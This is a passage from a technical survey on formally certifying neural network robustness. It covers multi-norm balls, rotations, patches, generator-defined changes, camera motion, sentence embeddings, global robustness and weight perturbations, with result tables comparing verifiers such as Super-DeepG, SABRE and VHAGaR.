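A ReLU network may not be affine between the balls, so in the two-input example it could misclassify $(1.1, 0.5)$, which lies in the hull but in neither ball. The argument still works if both balls lie in a single linear region of the network, because that region is convex and therefore contains the hull. For the usual CIFAR-10 radii, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes l2 robustness as guaranteed for an affine classifier but only "plausible" for a ReLU network.

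Croce and Hein therefore used the theorem to design a training penalty that pushes the boundaries of the linear region and the decision boundaries away from each training image, in both l1 and l-infinity distance. They then ran standard verifiers for the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. Their CIFAR-10 network had 6,244 ReLUs and 53% standard accuracy. They certified 35.4% of the first 1,000 test images for all three norms, at radii of 2 (l1), 0.1 (l2) and 2/255 (l-infinity). None of the other training methods they tried exceeded 2%.

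Those figures are low partly because verifiers failed to certify images that attacks also failed to break. One MNIST network trained for l-infinity certificates had 95.6% certified accuracy at l-infinity radius 0.1. The verifier certified none of its images at l1 radius 1, although the network misclassified only 3.6% of them under l1 attacks.

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) later trained larger networks in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. They used CNN-7, which has more than 10 million weights in the version that Mao and colleagues trained. Mao and colleagues kept to l-infinity because the shape of an l2 ball is hard to track after a linear layer and a ReLU. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem during training by adapting SABR so that its small box surrounds an adversarial example from the l2 ball. They train on whichever norm gives the larger loss and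 add a term that keeps the bounds for the two norms similar. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent.

| Training | Standard | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| l2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Both, from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| Both, by fine-tuning an l-infinity network | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

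Training from scratch for both norms lowers standard accuracy and l-infinity certified accuracy by only about two points each, but the l1 radius is a twelfth of the usual one. The paper describes its method as the first deterministic certification method for several norms, although Croce and Hein had produced such certificates five years earlier.

### Rotations and other geometric changes

To rotate an image by an angle $\theta$, a program computes each pixel of the new image by finding where that point was in the old one. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest four. Every pixel value is therefore a known function of the single number $\theta$.

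The simplest way to certify a range of angles is to find the lowest and highest value of each pixel and give the verifier the resulting box. This discards the connection between the pixels. Suppose an edge moves across two pixels as $t$, a rescaled angle, goes from 0 to 1. One pixel brightens from 0 to 1, the other darkens from 1 to 0, and the margin is their sum minus 0.5. The box allows both pixels to be 0 at once, which no rotation produces, and the margin there is −0.5.

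Bounds that are linear in the angle preserve the relation between the pixels. If the first pixel is always at least $t - 0.1$ and the second at least $0.9 - t$, then $t$ cancels in their sum, which is at least 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.3.

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a system called DeepG that computes such bounds for rotations, scaling and combinations of geometric changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain how it finds a lower line for a pixel:

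1. Choose some angles in the interval and compute the rotated image at each.
2. Find the line that stays at or below the pixel's value at all these angles with the smallest average gap.
3. Compute a limit $L$ on how fast the gap can change as the angle changes.
4. Cut the interval into short pieces and measure the gap at the middle of each. In a piece of width $w$, the gap can fall at most $Lw/2$ below its value at the middle. If it could become negative, lower the line by that amount.

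For example, suppose that no gap at a midpoint is negative, $L$ is 2 per degree and the pieces are 0.01 degrees wide. Lowering the line by 0.01 then makes it valid for every angle. The verifier treats the angle as the network's input, so bounds carried back through the network end in a linear function of one number instead of 3,072.

Super-DeepG, the system of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, replaces the slow optimisation steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. They compared it with DeepG and FGV, an interval method from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022). The network, which was not trained specifically for FGV, correctly classifies 74 of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, and the certificates cover all rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction.

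| Method | Width of each interval | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 1° | 65% | 2,390 seconds |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.9 seconds |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44 seconds |

Making FGV's intervals ten times narrower did not help. This comparison exaggerates how much is lost by describing rotations with boxes, because FGV also uses interval bounds inside the network. Part of Super-DeepG's speed advantage over DeepG comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

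Interval bounds do much better on networks trained for them, as with l-infinity balls. Earlier deterministic methods were too slow for such training because they took so long to describe the rotated images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with FGV had 80.5% standard accuracy, and FGV certified 63.2% of the test images for the same range of angles.

The largest network in these experiments, the TinyImageNet classifier from the verification competition, has 3.6 million weights. Super-DeepG certified 18 of its first 100 test images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, although the network had not been trained for rotations.

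*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses several connected line segments to bound each pixel more tightly than a pair of lines would. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, split into 6-degree intervals, it certified 91% of the images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. But with 1-degree intervals, Super-DeepG certified 98% and still took less time than the piecewise linear method. With only one angle to vary, splitting the range more finely was more effective than tightening the bounds.

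All these proofs apply to images that a program produces by rotating a stored picture. A tilted camera also captures new content at the edges and different noise, which the formula leaves out.

### Patches

A patch attack replaces a small region of the image, wherever the attacker chooses. A verifier can handle each position separately, because a single box containing every possible patch would let every pixel take any value and could not give a useful proof. A 2-by-2 patch has 961 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image. For each one, 12 values range freely from 0 to 1 and the other 3,060 stay fixed. The image has a certificate if the bounds prove robustness at all 961 positions.

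In 2020, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used interval bounds in this way. Jiang and colleagues applied their method to 2-by-2 patches on networks not trained against patches. It certified 68.9% of MNIST images for a network trained at l-infinity radius 0.3, but no CIFAR-10 images for one trained at 8/255. An attacker who can already change every MNIST pixel by 0.3 gains less from a patch than one who can change every CIFAR-10 pixel by only 8/255. Training against perturbations in several norms raised the certified share to about 77% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10.

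Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published another method in the same year that needs no bounds inside the network. The network classifies the image many times, each time from a single narrow vertical band, and the class with the most votes wins. On a CIFAR-10 image, bands four pixels wide have 32 possible positions if they wrap around the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight of them. Each altered vote can reduce the leader's margin over a rival by two, so a lead of more than 16 votes certifies the prediction. The method works for any architecture, but the network has to recognise objects from narrow bands.

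These certificates cover only patches up to an assumed maximum size. They cover two separate patches only if the verifier checks every pair of positions or the vote count allows for both.

### Generators, cameras and sentence embeddings

Many changes to an image, such as different weather or lighting, have no simple formula. One solution is to train a generator $G$ that turns an image $x$ and a few numbers $t$ into an altered image. A verifier can then treat $f(G(x,t))$ as one network and certify it for a box of values of $t$. The box can be small even if the pixels change a lot.

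In the distribution-shift benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator slants handwritten digits and a classifier then classifies them. The combined network has up to 855,000 weights, and its inputs are a fixed image and a short list of numbers that describes the slant. Slanting also has an exact formula, which Super-DeepG uses, so the benchmark is mainly a test case for handling changes that have no such formula.

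In the aircraft taxiing benchmark, two parameters give the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and two more, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. A generator turns these four numbers into a camera image, which the controller uses to decide how to steer. A proof can then cover a range of aircraft positions, which is closer to what an engineer wants to know than a range of pixel values. But it covers only the images that the generator produces, so it does not apply to real images containing, for example, a shadow or a wet runway that the generator cannot draw.

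The camera-motion benchmark, MetaRoom, uses measured geometry instead of a learned generator. Its designers scanned rooms as dense point clouds, computed the image a camera would see from each position, and recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values as the camera moved. These ranges form a box, on which the tools verify classifiers with up to 7.4 million weights. This box has the same weakness as a box around rotated images, which may be one reason the camera movements are so small.

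If each box allows movements of 0.00001 metres in each direction, covering one centimetre along one axis would take 500 boxes, which is feasible. Covering one centimetre along all three axes would take 125 million, not counting camera rotation. The proof also assumes that the recorded limits hold between the positions for which the designers computed images.

For text, the competition's sentence classifiers use the box around known rewordings described earlier. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers made the rewordings by changing characters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase whole sentences. The box misses other rewordings, and it may also contain the vector of a sentence with a different meaning, in which case the proof would guarantee a wrong answer. A verifier cannot detect either problem because it receives only vectors of 30 numbers.

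### Every input in a region

All the certificates above start from a particular image or sentence, and certifying many inputs does not remove this limitation. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in l-infinity. Balls of radius 0.1 around the test images therefore never touch, and nearly all of the space between them remains unchecked. Their method verifies similar inputs together, which made complete verification 2.3 times faster on average, but it gives no guarantee outside the chosen balls.

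Global robustness is a statement about all pairs of nearby inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for a region $\Omega$ and one of the network's outputs $f_k$:

$$\text{for all } x, x' \in \Omega \text{ with } \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon: \quad |f_k(x) - f_k(x')| \le \delta.$$

A classifier cannot give the same answer for every such pair if the region contains a decision boundary, since two inputs can lie just on either side of it. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) therefore look for the smallest $\delta$ such that every input classified with a confidence of at least $\delta$ keeps its class after any allowed change. Confidence here is the predicted class's margin over the highest-scoring other class.

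In the example with two ReLUs, moving each coordinate of the input by up to $\varepsilon$ changes the margin by at most $2\varepsilon$ from any starting point. At radius 0.5, every input with a margin above 1 is therefore robust. Once someone has proved such a threshold, certifying a new input takes only one run of the network.

The proof is harder than for a single input because both $x$ and $x'$ vary. The verifier has to analyse two copies of the network, each over the whole region, which makes many more ReLUs unstable. It also has to track how close the copies' values are. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1 in each copy and differs by at most 0.1 between them. Bounding the two outputs separately puts each between 0 and 1, which allows a difference of 1, although they can actually differ by at most 0.1.

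RaVeN, an earlier verifier that Fukuda and colleagues build on, bounds the differences directly. If the difference $\Delta$ between the two inputs of a ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then the difference between the outputs lies between $0.5\Delta - 0.05$ and $0.5\Delta + 0.05$. When $\Delta$ is zero, the outputs must be equal, but these bounds allow them to differ by up to 0.05. Fukuda and colleagues' method, SABRE, reduces this error by splitting on the sign of $\Delta$. If $\Delta \ge 0$, the output difference lies between 0 and $\Delta$. Its exact value still depends on whether each copy of the ReLU is active, so SABRE is incomplete.

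They ran it on 817 questions, with time limits ranging from 7 minutes to 2 hours. The last column includes the questions RaVeN had already settled.

| Network | Units | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 109 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 85 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,862 | 158 | 33 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 6,287 | 117 | 42 |

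For ACAS Xu, the region comes from the aircraft's operating range. For the image networks, the region is only a small box around one image, with a radius of at most 12/256, and the two inputs differ by at most 3/256. The image results are therefore closer to ordinary local certificates than the word "global" suggests.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen consider every possible image, including meaningless noise. Their verifier, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper limits on the confidence threshold. If it finds an image with a confidence of 10 that changes class, the threshold must be above 10. A mixed-integer solver supplies the upper limit. On small MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average gap between the limits after three hours was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for the verifier Marabou. In an experiment that placed a black 3-by-3 square at the centre of MNIST images, VHAGaR found the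 exact confidence above which the square cannot turn a 2 into a 3.

The gap is in units of the network's scores, so its practical importance depends on how large the margins of real images are. Including noise makes the guarantee broader, but it can raise the threshold above what would suffice for real images. Restricting the proof to meaningful images would require a formal definition of them, which nobody has.

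A network can also provide global robustness by design. The l-infinity distance networks described earlier have a threshold of $2\varepsilon$ for every input, so no verifier has to compare two copies. Networks that similarly limit the effect of l2 changes with a Lipschitz bound, such as LipNeXt, have up to a billion weights, while verifiers that compare copies have handled networks of about 10,000 units. But the designer has to use a special architecture built for a single norm, which Jiang and colleagues give as a reason why such designs do not readily extend to several norms.

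### Changed weights

The weights can vary as well as the input, for example because a chip stores them imprecisely. If the input is fixed and only the first layer's weights change, that layer's output is a linear function of the weights, so a verifier can treat the weights as inputs that vary within a box. If weights in later layers also change, they multiply values that are themselves changing, so the verifier must bound products of two varying quantities, as it does for attention. The library auto_LiRPA can compute bounds for perturbed weights.

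Changing the inputs and weights together can reduce the margin more than either change alone. In the example with two ReLUs, changing the inputs by up to 1 reduces the smallest margin from 2.5 to 0.5. Changing each first-layer weight by up to 0.1 has no effect at the original input, because both inputs are zero there. With both changes, the smallest margin is 0.1, at the corner $(1,1)$. The network's answer still doesn't change, but separate proofs for the inputs and the weights would not have established this.

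### Remaining assumptions

For each type of certificate, the table gives the largest network in the experiments and benchmarks above. It leaves out weight changes, for which this section gave only a worked example.

| Perturbation | What the proof covers | Largest network | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1, l2 and l-infinity | all three balls around one image | CNN-7, about 10 million weights | the label is correct throughout all three balls |
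| Rotation | every angle in a range | residual network, 3.6 million weights | the rotation formula matches the real change |
| Patch | every position and content of a small patch | CNN-7, about 10 million weights | the patch is no larger than the stated size |
| Learned changes | every image the generator makes from a box of parameters | image generators, up to 68 million weights | the generator can produce the real images |
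| Camera movement | a box around computed images | convolutional, 7.4 million weights | the scan is accurate and the box misses no position |
| Rewording | a box around sentence vectors | 128 ReLUs after a fixed language model | the box contains the rewordings and no sentence with another meaning |
| All pairs of nearby inputs, by comparing copies | a chosen region | convolutional, 9,518 units | the region contains the inputs that occur in use |
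| All pairs of nearby inputs, by design | the whole input space | l2 network, a billion weights | inputs in use have large enough margins and correct labels |
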